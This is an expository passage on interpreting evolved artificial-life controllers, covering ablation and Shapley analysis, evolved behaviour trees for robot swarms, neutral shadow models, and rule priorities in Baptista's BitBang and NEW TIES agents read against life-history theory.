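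Moreno and colleagues studied digital organisms made of many cells, each of which runs an evolved program. They disabled instructions one at a time and kept each change that made no difference to resource levels over 2,048 updates of a small test world. But when they let altered organisms compete with the originals, 21 of these changes reduced fitness. They suspect that the first test was too short, or its world too small, for some instructions to have an effect.

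They also noticed that an organism can depend on a sensor without using the information from it. To tell the two apart, they gave one part of a cell the readings meant for another, rather than switching sensors off. The random number in Baptista's world illustrates the difference. If we fixed it at 0, the agent would turn left at the nest until it starved, so it needs the number. But two agents could exchange random numbers and search as well as before, whereas if they exchanged food directions, they would often go the wrong way.

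Removing a rule cannot show what priority it has. Without rule 2, Baptista's agent never eats, so it starves within 100 units of time. Without rule 1, it never breeds (if the random number stays the same throughout a pass) but can live to 500. The eating rule is far more important for survival, even though the breeding rule comes before it.

Some ablations are too coarse to test a reading. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) replaces the entire controller of its simulated creatures with a random one, and their net gain in resources stays close to zero. This shows that the evolved controller matters, but not how it works.

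### When two rules back each other up

Ablation can also fail because one rule takes over from another. Suppose that an agent can reach food up to 20 units away and has this list:

1. If energy is above 18, reproduce.
2. If food is within reach, eat.
3. If the nearest food is at most 20 units away, eat.
4. Otherwise, turn left.

The agent starts with 10 units of energy and always has food within reach. A meal provides 3 units, a birth takes 12, and we ignore the cost of staying alive. The agent eats three times and breeds, and from then on it breeds after every fourth meal. This is what happens over 30 actions:

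| Rules removed | Meals | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 6 |
| Rule 2 | 24 | 6 |
| Rule 3 | 24 | 6 |
| Rules 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either eating rule alone changes nothing, so someone who tested one rule at a time might conclude that neither matters. Counting the rules the agent uses would not correct this mistake, because rule 3 never fires while rule 2 is in place. We can ignore an unreachable rule when predicting what the intact agent will do, but not when predicting the effect of an ablation.

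One remedy is to remove rules in combination and calculate each rule's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. We take out both eating rules, put them back one at a time, and credit each with the offspring gained when it returns. Rule 2 gains six offspring if it returns first and none if it returns second, so its average over the two orders is three. The same is true of rule 3, and the two values add up to the intact agent's six offspring. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* presents a method like this for analyzing how evolved agents' neural networks function.

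In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) show that a neuron's apparent importance can depend on which parts of the network are removed. They evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders and then removed parts of it. Removing one neuron had little effect on the score, yet cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. When they removed parts in many combinations, the same neuron was the most influential.

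The number of combinations doubles with each added rule. Sixteen rules allow 65,536, and each needs repeated runs, so for longer lists researchers have to test a sample of the combinations. Testing only pairs may not be enough. Imielinski and Belta (2008), in *Exploiting the pathway structure of metabolism to reveal high-order epistasis*, searched a computer model of the bacterium *E. coli* for the smallest sets of reactions whose joint removal stops growth. They found over 11,000, a large majority of which contained five or more reactions.

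Moreno (2024), in *Methods to Estimate Cryptic Sequence Complexity*, proposes an approach that needs less computation. It removes parts of a program until removing any more would do measurable harm, and repeats this to produce a set of minimal versions, or "skeletons". A part with back-ups is missing from many skeletons but vital in those that contain it. In the example above, every skeleton would keep either rule 2 or rule 3, and removing that rule would eliminate all six offspring. The method found 80 of 94 redundant sites in an artificial genome with known effects. Moreno has not yet dealt with random variation between runs, which any test on living agents would face.

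Back-ups may be common in evolved controllers. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* found that high mutation rates tended to favour organisms that tolerate mutations well. But tolerance can have a simpler cause than back-ups. The circuits evolved in *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity* (2017) tolerated mutations largely because the working part of each circuit was small, so most mutations fell outside it.

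### Evolved behaviour trees for robot swarms

Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, tested an evolved, readable controller on a swarm of 25 real kilobots, small cheap robots that all ran the same controller. The robots started in a nest area, picked up food by entering a surrounding food area, and delivered it by returning to the nest. The evolutionary algorithm scored controllers on the amount of food delivered and penalized those that took up too much of the robots' memory.

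Each controller was a behaviour tree, a structure widely used in video games. The program works through the tree from the top twice a second, and each branch returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails. A selection node tries its branches in order until one succeeds, much as a program goes through a rule list.

The researchers ran evolution 25 times, took the best tree overall and removed its redundant lines by hand. This left a selection node with three clauses. The first moves the robot forward while it is outside the food area. The second applies inside the food area and makes the robot turn left and move forward until it is out. The first clause then takes over and is likely to carry the robot back to the nest. The third adds some left turns when the second fails.

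The tree scored 0.075 in simulation and 0.058 on the real robots. These scores show that the controller works, but not that the explanation is right. The simulated robots' paths are better evidence for the explanation because they show the predicted pattern. Jones and colleagues add that understanding one robot's tree is not enough to predict how the whole swarm will behave.

Part of the third clause applies only if the robot gets 59 mm closer to the nest within half a second. Jones and colleagues conclude that this part can never succeed because the robots are far too slow. However, a robot estimates its distance from the nest using its neighbours' messages, and assumes 500 mm if it receives none. The estimate is an average over five updates, so if a message then put the nest 100 mm away, the estimate would drop by 80 mm at once. This part of the clause may therefore sometimes succeed, although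 the only result would be another left turn. Logging whether it ever succeeds would settle the question.

Jones (2020), in *Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms*, evolved behaviour trees for nine robots that had to push a frisbee towards one end of an arena. His software cut one tree from 134 nodes to 20. To check the result, he ran both versions in the same simulation for 60 seconds of simulated time and compared every position, sensor reading and motor command. This test is stricter than measuring fidelity, which allows some choices to differ, but it covers only the situations that come up in those 60 seconds.

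Jones's reading is that the robots actively steer the frisbee the right way, but robots that simply drive forward might also push it the right way by luck. To test this, he placed two robots where driving forward would push the frisbee sideways, and compared the evolved tree with a simple one that only drove forward and avoided collisions. The simple tree pushed the frisbee sideways, while the evolved tree corrected its course. He then ran each tree from 100,000 random starting positions. Most runs with the simple tree scored around zero, whereas the evolved tree's median score stayed well above that and fell only gradually as the robots started further away.

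A constructed situation can distinguish between two explanations that both fit an agent's ordinary behaviour. For Baptista's agent, we could place two copies on empty ground, one with its flag on and the other with it off. The first should turn on the spot until it starves, and the second should wander. But if a situation never occurs in the agent's normal life, the result shows only how the rules would make the agent behave there, because selection could not have acted on that behaviour.

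Another of Jones's trees depended on a quirk in the program that ran it, which nobody could have found by reading the tree alone. The program lets a tree set the robot's target speed only once per update, and marks an unset speed as "not a number". One node did arithmetic on that value and got "not a number" again, so the speed still looked unset and a later node could set it.

Jones also used his reading of the first tree to adjust four of its numbers by hand, which raised its score from 0.27 to 0.30. Single robots became much better at pushing the frisbee. However, in small swarms, the original tree's performance had grown faster than the number of robots, and the adjusted tree's did not.

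### Comparing separate runs

A correct reading of one agent may not apply to others that evolved in the same world. The five best kilobot trees from separate runs used different senses and different kinds of node, and these differences had no obvious link to their scores. Jones and colleagues suggest that the task may have several solutions.

Agents from the same run are not independent evidence, so the sample size is the number of runs. Baptista found that once an agent forages well, most later agents in that run descend from it. If 250 of them put breeding above eating, they may all have inherited that order from one ancestor.

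The settings that produced Baptista's printed list for the ant world led to 13 successful runs. If breeding came first in at least 11 of them, that would be good evidence of a general tendency, because it would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if each order were equally likely. But Baptista prints only one list for the ant world. The two orders also may not be equally likely by chance, since that depends on how lists mutate and which survive.

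### Selection or chance

A neutral shadow model estimates what chance alone would produce. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) applies such a model to 20 runs of the Tree of Life Simulation, each 2 million time steps long. In this simulation, agents eat one another and inherit traits such as speed and maximum energy. Each trait value, such as a speed of 3, gains one point for every time step on which it exists in the population.

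A value can last by luck, so a shadow population runs alongside the real one. Every birth or death in the real population causes one in the shadow, but there the program applies it to a randomly chosen trait value. At regular intervals, for instance every 1,000 steps, the program resets the shadow to match the real population so that the two do not drift too far apart. The corrected score of value *i* is

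*a<sub>i</sub>* = *R<sub>i</sub>* − *S<sub>i</sub>*

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the number of steps on which the value exists in the real population and *S<sub>i</sub>* the number on which it exists in the shadow. A value that lasts 900 steps in the real population and 600 in the shadow scores 300. If it lasts 950 steps in the shadow, it scores −50, and its 900 real steps are no evidence that selection kept it.

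Before the correction, total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 of the 20 runs, levelled off in 4, and was unclear in the other 8. After the correction, it did not keep growing in any run and even declined. De Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye, but all 20 corrected runs gave the same result. They were testing whether adaptation keeps accumulating, so selection may still have preserved some of the traits.

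To use a shadow model on rule lists, researchers would have to group similar rules or track a feature such as "breeding is listed above eating", because an exact rule such as "if energy is above 18.4609, reproduce" might seldom arise twice. They would need a record of every birth, death and rule list, and would have to leave out agents that the program itself had added. The shadow model would also have to copy and mutate whole lists, because offspring inherit their rules together.

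Even then, useless rules could look useful. When a good forager's descendants take over, every rule in its list spreads with them, including rules that can never fire. Compared with the shadow model, all of these rules would appear to last longer than expected by chance. The rules that can never fire could serve as a second comparison, since mutations to them usually don't change the agent's behaviour. If selection maintains the order of rules 1 and 2 in Baptista's list, that order should last for more generations than the order of rules 13 to 16, which never fire.

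## From the order of rules to a claim about priorities

Baptista's rule list from his ant world places "reproduce" above "eat", and running the agent can confirm that it breeds first whenever both rules apply. That alone is not enough to conclude that the agent prioritizes reproduction over feeding. The agent must also have had a choice, and the reader needs to know what the agent gives up by breeding in that world and what it risks by waiting.

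### Chosen and automatic reproduction

In BitBang, "reproduce" is one of the actions a controller can select. Baptista made it an action so that the designer would not have to specify when agents breed. The program forces reproduction only when the population falls below 20. Of the six earlier systems he compares, Tierra, Avida, Geb and New Ties also leave the decision to the agent. In ECHO the system triggers reproduction, and in PolyWorld the system does so at first and the agents take over later.

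Automatic reproduction is still common. Wang and colleagues use it in their grass world, and so do Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*. Hamon's agents can only move or stay put. They lose 0.025 units of energy per time step and gain 1 from each resource they consume. An agent whose energy stays above a threshold for 140 steps produces an offspring, whatever its controller is doing at the time. Breeding and eating never compete for the same time step, so there are no conflict states between them. An agent can affect when it breeds only through its energy, and anything that raises its energy also brings the next birth closer.

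In such a world, a choice between eating now and eating later can still look like a choice between eating and breeding. Hamon and colleagues put 50 evolved agents into small test worlds and found nine that ate less readily where food was plentiful. These agents stayed close to the food and let it spread into neighbouring cells. This leaves them more to eat later, and the researchers point out that it also helps their offspring, which are born in the same place.

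In other worlds, the controller can also select reproduction, but the program limits when it succeeds. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), the "reproduce" action works only if the agent is at least 100 time steps old and has at least 85 units of energy, and the population is below 2,500. Bejjani and colleagues' agents can also select "reproduce" at any time, but they succeed only once they carry enough resources for a child.

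Suppose that agents in the first of these worlds usually breed at about 85 units. Their controllers may wait for that level, or they may try much earlier and fail until they reach it. We could find out by lowering the world's limit for breeding to, say, 60. If the agents then bred at 60, the world's limit had set the old threshold, not their controllers. For Baptista's ant-world agent, we can tell from the rule list, because rule 1 requires 18.46 units although a birth takes only 12.

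Worlds also differ in how much of a newborn's energy comes from its parent. In the ant world, all of it does. In the world of Taylor-Davies and colleagues, the parent gives up 30 units, the energy in one and a half plants, and the program adds 35, so the newborn starts life with 65. Breeding early is much more worthwhile there, so an agent that bred as soon as it could would not necessarily be giving breeding any special importance.

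### Why the best threshold moves

Biologists face the same problem with real animals, and state-dependent life-history theory is their main tool for dealing with it. Houston and McNamara did much to develop it. An animal's state is anything about it that matters biologically, such as its energy reserves, and the theory asks which action is best in each state. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, start from an animal's reproductive value *V*(*x*, *t*), the number of surviving offspring that an animal in state *x* can expect to produce from time *t* onwards. The value of taking action *u* is then

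*H*(*x*, *t*; *u*) = *B*(*x*, *t*; *u*) + E<sub>*u*</sub>[*V*(*X*(*t*+1), *t*+1)]

where *B* is the expected number of surviving offspring that the action produces at once, and the second term is the average reproductive value of the state in which it leaves the animal. A dead animal has a value of 0. The best action is the one with the highest *H*, and that highest *H* is the animal's reproductive value now. Given the values at some final time, one can work backwards to find the best action in every state.

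Eating produces no offspring immediately, so a meal counts only through the second term. The theory measures meals and births in the same unit, future offspring. An animal that followed it perfectly might spend nearly all its life eating, but each meal would still be worth only the offspring it made possible. We can use the theory to work out which action is better in a given state, but the question of whether eating or breeding matters more in general plays no part in it.

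McNamara and colleagues illustrate this with a vole that can stay under cover or come out for food. Every time step uses 1 unit of energy, the food contains *e* units, and a predator kills the vole with probability *z* if it comes out. Coming out is better if

*V*(*x* + *e* − 1) − *V*(*x* − 1) > *z* *V*(*x* + *e* − 1)

with all values taken at the next time step. The left side is what the food is worth in future offspring. The right side is the risk of death times what the vole would lose by dying. Food is usually worth less to a well-fed vole, which also has more to lose, so there is a critical level of reserves above which the vole should stay hidden. The greater the danger, the lower that level.

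An invented example shows that a breeding threshold moves in the same way. An animal feeds at a patch, leaves to breed, and then searches for a new patch. While feeding, it gains 1 unit of energy per time step, and on each step a predator kills it with probability *m*. A birth takes 4 units. If the animal leaves with 4 + *k* units, it has *k* left after the birth, enough for *k* steps of searching. On each step of the search it finds a new patch with probability *p*, and it starves if it finds none within *k* steps. To keep the sums simple, no predator attacks during the search, and the animal always starts at a new patch with no energy in reserve.

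The chance that it lives to breed is *q* = (1 − *m*)<sup>4+*k*</sup>, and the chance that it then finds another patch is *s* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Its expected number of offspring, *R*, satisfies *R* = *q*(1 + *sR*), which gives

*R* = *q* / (1 − *qs*)

Trying each value of *k* gives the best threshold for a particular world:

| Chance of finding a patch, per step | Risk of death while feeding, per step | Best energy at which to breed | Left after the birth | Expected offspring |
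|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 9 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 25% | 2% | 12 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 8% | 6 | 2 | 1.1 |

When food is harder to find, the animal should build up a larger reserve before it breeds. When feeding is more dangerous, it should breed sooner, because it may not live to use the reserve. All three animals follow the same policy of leaving as many offspring as possible, and their thresholds differ only because their environments do. Someone who saw only the thresholds might think that the animal in the last row cares most about breeding.

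Griffen (2018), in *Reproductive skipping as an optimal life history strategy*, applies the theory to female southern elephant seals, which sometimes skip a breeding season. In his model, a female that breeds regains about 37 per cent of her mass on the foraging trip that follows, while one that skips gains 50 per cent because she keeps feeding while the others are ashore. The masses at which skipping is best depend on how a female's chance of survival varies with her mass. The advantage of being able to skip grows at a diminishing rate as years with poor food become more common.

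Some models of animal behaviour work out the best decision for each state. *A review of bioenergetic modelling for marine mammal populations* describes fixed rules, such as those based on a threshold, as the alternative. The breeding rule of Baptista's agent is a fixed rule that fires at 18.46 units whether or not any food is in view, so at best it suits the average conditions of the ant world. The settings of that run allowed rules with two conditions joined by "and", which could have made the threshold depend on the surroundings, but none evolved in this list.

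An agent may have to put one activity first because of how its controller is built. A rule list has to pick one action at a time, but *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain* models an animal that can divide each time step between foraging and reproduction in any proportion.

### Day, night and caves

If selection has shaped a priority, the priority should change when its advantages and disadvantages do. Baptista's day-and-night experiments test this for sleeping and foraging. He added a cycle of light and darkness, lasting 100 units of time, to his basic foraging world. An agent can see 200 units of distance in full light, and its range shrinks in proportion as the light fades. It burns 0.11 units of energy per unit of time when it moves and 0.07 when it sleeps. Sleeping instead of moving for half a cycle saves 2 units of energy, two thirds of what a food item provides.

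He ran the world thirty times at each of three settings for the lowest light level. The actual minimum varied randomly each night, from the setting to 10 above it. The second column below follows from his formula for vision.

| Lowest light level | How far agents see in the darkest part of the night | Runs that evolved foraging | Of these, runs with self-sustaining breeding | Of these, runs in step with the day |
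|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–20 | 28 | 21 | 23 |
| 10 | 20–40 | 23 | 21 | 15 |
| 20 | 40–60 | 28 | 24 | 1 |

(The last two columns both count from the runs that evolved foraging.)

Agents can eat food up to 20 units away. With the darkest nights, they can see no further than that in the middle of the night, so they gain little by staying awake, and in most runs they evolved to rest at night. With the lightest nights, they can still find food, and only one run in 28 developed a daily cycle of activity. In one of the other runs, the agents moved day and night, and the population grew to about 350, compared with about 200 in the example runs with darker nights.

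Baptista also changed the agents' eyesight during a run. After 100,000 units of time, he switched it every 10,000 units between a kind that works best in light and one that works best in the dark. In the basic version of this experiment, 24 of 30 populations had adapted to the daily cycle before the first switch. They shrank and lost their rhythm when their eyesight changed, but on average they recovered in 6.4 of the ten periods. This recovery would be hard to explain if the daily rhythm were an accident of ancestry. The same approach would work for breeding, for instance by making births take more energy halfway through a run.

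The cave experiments were meant to be harder. The first half of each run was the ordinary day-and-night world with the darkest nights. Then 10, 20 or 50 square caves appeared, where the light level is always 0. An agent that sleeps whenever it is dark will fall asleep in a cave and never wake up. In an earlier study by Mirolli and Parisi, agents that sensed only the light level could not tell caves from night, and needed an internal clock. Baptista expected his populations to collapse. With 50 caves, 9 of the 23 populations that had adapted to the first world collapsed, but the other 14 recovered and regained their daily rhythm. In the recovered run that he plots, about 80 per cent of agents entered at least one cave, so they weren't just avoiding the caves.

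To find out how they managed it, he read two lists from that run, one from before the caves appeared and one from after the recovery. The table below shows their working rules in order, leaving out rules that can never fire and rules that fire only if the light exactly matches an arbitrary decimal.

| Place | Agent born at time 84,536, before the caves | Agent born at time 183,513, after the recovery |
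|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food on the right: turn right | Food within reach: eat |
| 2 | Light below 36.37: sleep | Light equal to food direction: move forward |
| 3 | Energy above 16.72: reproduce | Food on the left: turn left |
| 4 | Food within reach: eat | Energy above 16.72: reproduce |
| 5 | Food on the left or none in view: turn left | Food ahead: move forward |
| 6 | Otherwise: move forward | Light above 11.84: turn right |
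| 7 | | Light above food direction: sleep |

The second rule on the right solves the problem by comparing a light level with a direction code. The two seem unrelated, but both are exactly 0 when the agent is in a cave with no food in view. On open ground, the minimum light level at night is a random number between 0 and 10, so it is almost never exactly 0. The rule therefore makes the agent walk on when it is in a cave and lets it sleep at night. Baptista had not designed the caves to be recognisable in this way. He found the rule, or a small variation of it, in every agent he analysed from runs that recovered.

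This is the thesis's best case for readable controllers. The population curves showed that the agents had recovered, but only the rules showed how. The explanation is also easy to test. If the light in each cave were a random number between 0 and 10, agents with this rule should fall asleep there and starve.

The explanation may not cover every recovery. With 20 caves, 19 of 22 populations recovered, and with 10 caves, 23 of 24 did. With so few caves, many agents never enter one, so a population could survive without any rule for getting out.

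Reading the lists strictly from the top also changes two numbers in Baptista's account. He says the first agent sleeps when the light is below 26.59, but its next rule also makes it sleep when the light is below 36.37. He gives the second agent's sleeping range as 3 to 11.84, but when no food is in view, it sleeps at any light above 0.

He does not comment on another difference between the two lists, which is that the first agent breeds before it eats and the second eats first. Their breeding thresholds agree to four decimal places (16.7159), so both almost certainly inherited the breeding rule from a common ancestor. Descendants of the same ancestor therefore had opposite priorities within one run, and both belonged to populations that kept up their numbers by breeding.

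The order of eating and breeding may have spread along with the rule for leaving caves, which is a simpler explanation than caves making eating more urgent. The order probably mattered little. With 200 food items scattered over a million square units, an agent has on average 0.25 items within reach. After a meal that takes it over the breeding threshold, the order matters only if there is more food within reach, which happens about 22 per cent of the time. Testing whether caves favour eating first would require the lists from all the recovered runs and from control runs that continued without caves.

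The first list gives another reason not to equate a rule's position with its importance. Its top rule is "turn right", which comes before sleeping, breeding and eating, but nobody would conclude that turning right matters most to the agent.

### Priority, adaptation and goal

The sentence "this agent puts reproduction before feeding" can express three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. It can mean that the agent breeds rather than feeds in the conflict states, which is the behavioural priority. It can mean that selection favoured this order because agents that had it left more offspring, which makes the order an adaptation. Or it can mean that the agent has offspring as a goal, so that something inside it represents that outcome and guides its actions towards it.

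We can establish the priority by reading the list and swapping the rules, but swapping needs some care even in a short list. The second cave-world agent has a copy of its eating rule directly above its breeding rule. The copy can never fire in that position, but if we moved the top eating rule to the bottom, the copy would take over and the agent would still eat before it bred.

McNamara and colleagues list four assumptions behind calling a trait an adaptation: the agent's ancestors faced a similar situation, they passed on the trait, they differed in it, and the differences affected how many surviving offspring they had. In BitBang, the program guarantees inheritance, and the experimenter knows when the world changed and so can tell whether the ancestors faced a similar situation. The experimenter still has to check that agents with the opposite rule order existed and that they did worse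 because of it. One could fill a world with equal numbers of agents that differ only in the order of the two rules, turn mutation off, and see which kind takes over in repeated runs. If the order decides only a few births, it may take many runs to detect an effect.

Another way to test for adaptation is to change how much a behaviour helps and see whether it evolves more when it helps more. Taylor-Davies and colleagues did this with an action that gives energy to a neighbour. In some worlds they made life harder for the young, for example by reducing the energy young agents gained from each plant. They ran each setting 20 times for 500,000 time steps. Agents fed others more often, and directed more of the feeding at their own offspring, where being fed did more to prolong the lives of the young. The size of this benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the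 amount of feeding.

The researchers then placed newborns at random instead of next to their parents. This weakened both relationships, as one would expect if the feeding had evolved because it helped relatives. A readable controller is not sufficient for a claim about adaptation, and this experiment shows that it is not necessary either, because the experiment supports such a claim even though the controllers were neural networks that nobody read.

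An adaptation can also go wrong outside the conditions in which it evolved. McNamara and colleagues expect selection to produce simple rules of thumb that work well enough in natural circumstances. For instance, many birds prefer to incubate the largest egg, and under artificial conditions they try to sit on objects too large to be eggs. The rule "sleep when it is dark" was likewise a good one until the caves appeared.

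None of this requires the agent to have a goal. A vole stays under cover when a hawk is overhead because it is frightened, and voles have this fear because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. As McNamara and colleagues explain, the first statement describes a mechanism and the second a function. Only the second involves offspring. Similarly, a breeding rule may exist because it led to more offspring, while the agent itself only compares its energy with a number.

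The distinction is easy to lose when a model has goals in its vocabulary. A model from 2001 by Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, is a good example. Its agents live in a row of 900 cells in which patches of grass appear. They can rest, move, jump over several cells, eat, or mate with a neighbour. A neural network with 63 weights chooses the action. It receives seven inputs about the agent's surroundings and two that the researchers call motivations, one for food and one for mating:

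*M<sub>E</sub>* = max{(*R*<sub>0</sub> − *R*) / *R*<sub>0</sub>, 0}

*M<sub>R</sub>* = min{*R* / *R*<sub>1</sub>, 1}

Here *R* is the agent's energy, *R*<sub>0</sub> is an "optimal" level, and *R*<sub>1</sub>, the level best suited to reproduction, is half of *R*<sub>0</sub>. An agent with no energy has a food motivation of 1 and a mating motivation of 0. The two motivations are equal when the agent's energy is a third of *R*<sub>0</sub>, and above that level the mating motivation is stronger.

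The researchers set the first generation's weights so that agents ate grass in their own cell, moved to grass in a neighbouring cell, tried to mate with any neighbour, and jumped away if they had neighbours on both sides. The weights on the two motivations started at zero.

In one series of runs the researchers suppressed the motivation inputs. They summarise the behaviour that evolved in three rules:

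1. If there is grass in view, go to it and eat it.
2. If there is a neighbour, try to mate.
3. If there is nothing in view, rest.

Only the third arose through evolution; the other two were present from the start and were retained. The researchers' starting weights also determined what an agent initially did when it saw both grass and a neighbour. Evolution could change this later, but any priority between eating and mating in these agents comes partly from the researchers' choice of weights.

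In the other series, where the motivation inputs worked, agents evolved a second level of control over the same three rules. Agents with little energy stopped mating, and only ate and rested. Agents with plenty of energy mostly tried to mate, though they sometimes ate. The researchers had not put this switch into the first generation, so it was a product of evolution. It also helped populations that had enough grass. With little grass, both kinds of population died out. With a moderate amount, only the one with motivations survived. With plenty, both survived, but the one with motivations grew larger. The paper presents these results as example runs and does not report how often they were repeated.

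Burtsev and colleagues conclude that purposeful behaviour emerged, but they define a motivation as a quantity that describes an agent's intention to reach a goal, and they wrote the two motivation formulas themselves. Both formulas depend only on the agent's energy, so when the researchers suppressed the motivation inputs, they also removed the agent's only information about its reserves. The comparison therefore shows that agents do better when they can sense their own energy, as state-dependent theory predicts. A mating attempt uses as much energy as five moves, and a child receives the energy of five portions of grass, so an agent that tries to mate with every neighbour regardless of its own hunger will waste energy it needs to survive.

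The model thus provides good evidence of a priority that changes with the agent's state, some evidence that the change is an adaptation, and no evidence that the agents represent a goal. If we renamed the two inputs "emptiness" and "fullness", the program would run the same way, and its agents would look like animals that sense how much energy they have stored. An inherited network that evaluates situations as good or bad for the agent is a better candidate for something like a goal. Ackley and Littman had already tried such a network, and Burtsev and colleagues mention it as a forerunner of their own idea.

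## Controllers that learn during life or blend their rules

Baptista's agents keep the same rule list for life, and a single rule decides each action. A printed list therefore describes the controller completely, except for any memory the rules can set, such as the pheromone flag. Other agents revise their controllers during life, so a printout is soon out of date. In some controllers, several rules act at once with different strengths, so rule order alone no longer settles conflicts.

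### The decision trees of NEW TIES

NEW TIES was a European project that simulated societies of agents. The agents live on a grid, eat plants, talk to one another and choose when to mate. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, describe their controllers, which are called decision Q-trees. The Q refers to Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. The trees have three main kinds of node:

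- A test node asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a plant ahead.
- A bias node chooses one of several branches at random, usually with unequal probabilities.
- An action node ends the path with an action.

Each branch below a bias node has a genetic bias *g*, which the agent inherits and cannot change, and a learned bias *l*, which rewards push up or down. The program sets negative biases to zero and scales each set so that it adds up to 1. The probability of taking branch *i* is then

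*p<sub>i</sub>* = *l<sub>i</sub>*(1 + *g<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *l<sub>j</sub>*(1 + *g<sub>j</sub>*)

Suppose a bias node has one branch for mating and one for eating, with genetic biases of 0.8 and 0.2. If the learned biases are equal, the agent mates 60 per cent of the time. If experience has moved them to 0.1 and 0.9, it mates 14 per cent of the time. The inherited part of the tree is the same in both cases.

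The formula gives learning much more influence than inheritance. A genetic bias can at most double the weight of a branch, whereas a learned bias of zero removes the branch. All learned biases start at zero, so the formula also gives a newborn no way to choose a branch.

Sometimes an agent ignores its biases and picks a branch at random, each equally likely, which lets it discover what other actions lead to. It does this half the time at birth and 5 per cent of the time from age 2,000. A young agent's behaviour is therefore partly random, whatever its tree.

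When two agents mate, the program builds the child's tree by replacing a random part of one parent's tree with a random part of the other's. It uses the trees the parents had at birth, so the child does not inherit what they learned.

### Agents that learned to stop mating

Griffioen and colleagues tested these agents in a world with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. A poisonous plant drained twice as much energy as an edible one provided. All 500 agents started with the same tree, which made them look for food but not avoid poison. They could mate from the age of 1,000 time steps, and each parent gave a third of its energy to the child.

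With evolution alone, the population died out after about 1,000 steps. This is a poor test of evolution because the oldest agents were 365 steps old at the start and could not mate until step 635, which left hardly any time for a second generation.

The researchers then added learning, with each action rewarded by the energy it gained or lost. The population lasted longer but had almost disappeared by step 15,000. Mating used more energy than any other action, so it usually received the worst reward, and the agents learned to avoid it. They bred about once every 3,000 steps, while their average age was only 1,000 steps. They still mated occasionally, because an agent has to mate at least once to learn how much energy mating uses, and because agents sometimes chose actions at random.

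To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the energy-based reward for mating with a fixed one of 0, 10,000 or 1,000,000. The population survived in all three cases. A reward of zero was enough because every action except mating and eating had a negative reward.

Reading the inherited tree would give the wrong priority here, because an agent whose tree favours mating at birth can have almost stopped mating by middle age. Marriott and Chebib (2014), in *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution*, found a related conflict in evolution, where selection for the ability to learn can suppress selection for reproduction.

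Learning also kept some badly adapted agents alive. Griffioen and colleagues found that agents with learning ate no better than the others during the first 1,000 steps, yet survived. They counted the agents' actions and found that those with learning often did nothing, which saved energy. In a second world, where the poison was half as strong, evolution alone could sustain the population. There, agents without learning came to avoid poison faster than agents with learning, probably because learning protected poor eaters from selection.

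The researchers found all this from population curves and counts of actions. They print no evolved tree, so their results do not show whether reading the trees would have revealed the same things.

### Rules passed from one agent to another

NEW TIES agents can also learn from each other. *Individual, Social and Evolutionary Adaptation in Collective Systems* (Haasdijk, Eiben and Winfield, 2010) describes a version in which an agent sometimes sends a nearby agent the path through its tree that led to its current action. For example, the message might mean "I'm moving because there is no food to pick up". The receiver may ignore the message, but otherwise it finds the most similar path in its own tree and adds a bias node where the two paths diverge, with its old path on one branch and the new one on the other. The new path gets a larger bias if the sender is older and has more energy than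 the receiver.

The researchers tested this with 250 "students", whose trees were partly random, and 100 agents with a hand-built tree that avoided poison. Between 0 and 50 of these 100 acted as teachers. Students could pass on what they had received, but individual learning was switched off and no new trees evolved. The researchers ran each setting 20 times for 4,000 steps.

Without teachers, just over half the plants that students ate were wholesome. With 5 or 50 teachers, the share rose to between 80 and 90 per cent. A single teacher also raised it substantially.

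The researchers knew that the teachers had the rule "if carrying a wholesome plant, eat", so they could search the students' trees for it. Some students had the rule by chance at the start, but this did not make the students as a whole eat better. Haasdijk and colleagues give two reasons. The rule could sit below other conditions that seldom held, and the action node might give little weight to eating. In their version, an action node chooses at random among all the actions, according to their weights. Finding a rule in a tree is therefore not enough to show that the agent follows it.

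The messages are also incomplete explanations. In *Social learning of skills and language*, Vogt and Haasdijk give examples such as "hungry, food, eat", which list the tests and the action but leave out the random choices between them. An agent that sends this message may act differently the next time it is hungry and sees food. Vogt and Haasdijk also let agents insert and delete nodes through individual learning, so even the tests in a tree can change during life.

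A useful snapshot of a decision Q-tree would have to include both sets of biases, the weights in the action nodes, and the agent's age, which determines how often it chooses at random. It would also have to mark the parts that the agent was not born with, since its offspring will not inherit them. It would be accurate only until the next reward, which changes the learned biases. A priority in such a tree is a probability at a certain age. For example, an agent might choose mating over eating in 60 per cent of conflict states when it is young and in 14 per cent later on.

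### Evolved questions with learned answers

In Custode and Iacca's (2020) *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees*, evolution sets the questions in the tree, and Q-learning sets the action at each leaf, where a path ends. Each leaf stores an estimate of the reward that will follow each action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Offspring inherit the questions but not the estimates. Unlike in NEW TIES, the experimenters score each tree on a task, and learning ends before they test it, so the final tree is fixed and can be read like any other.

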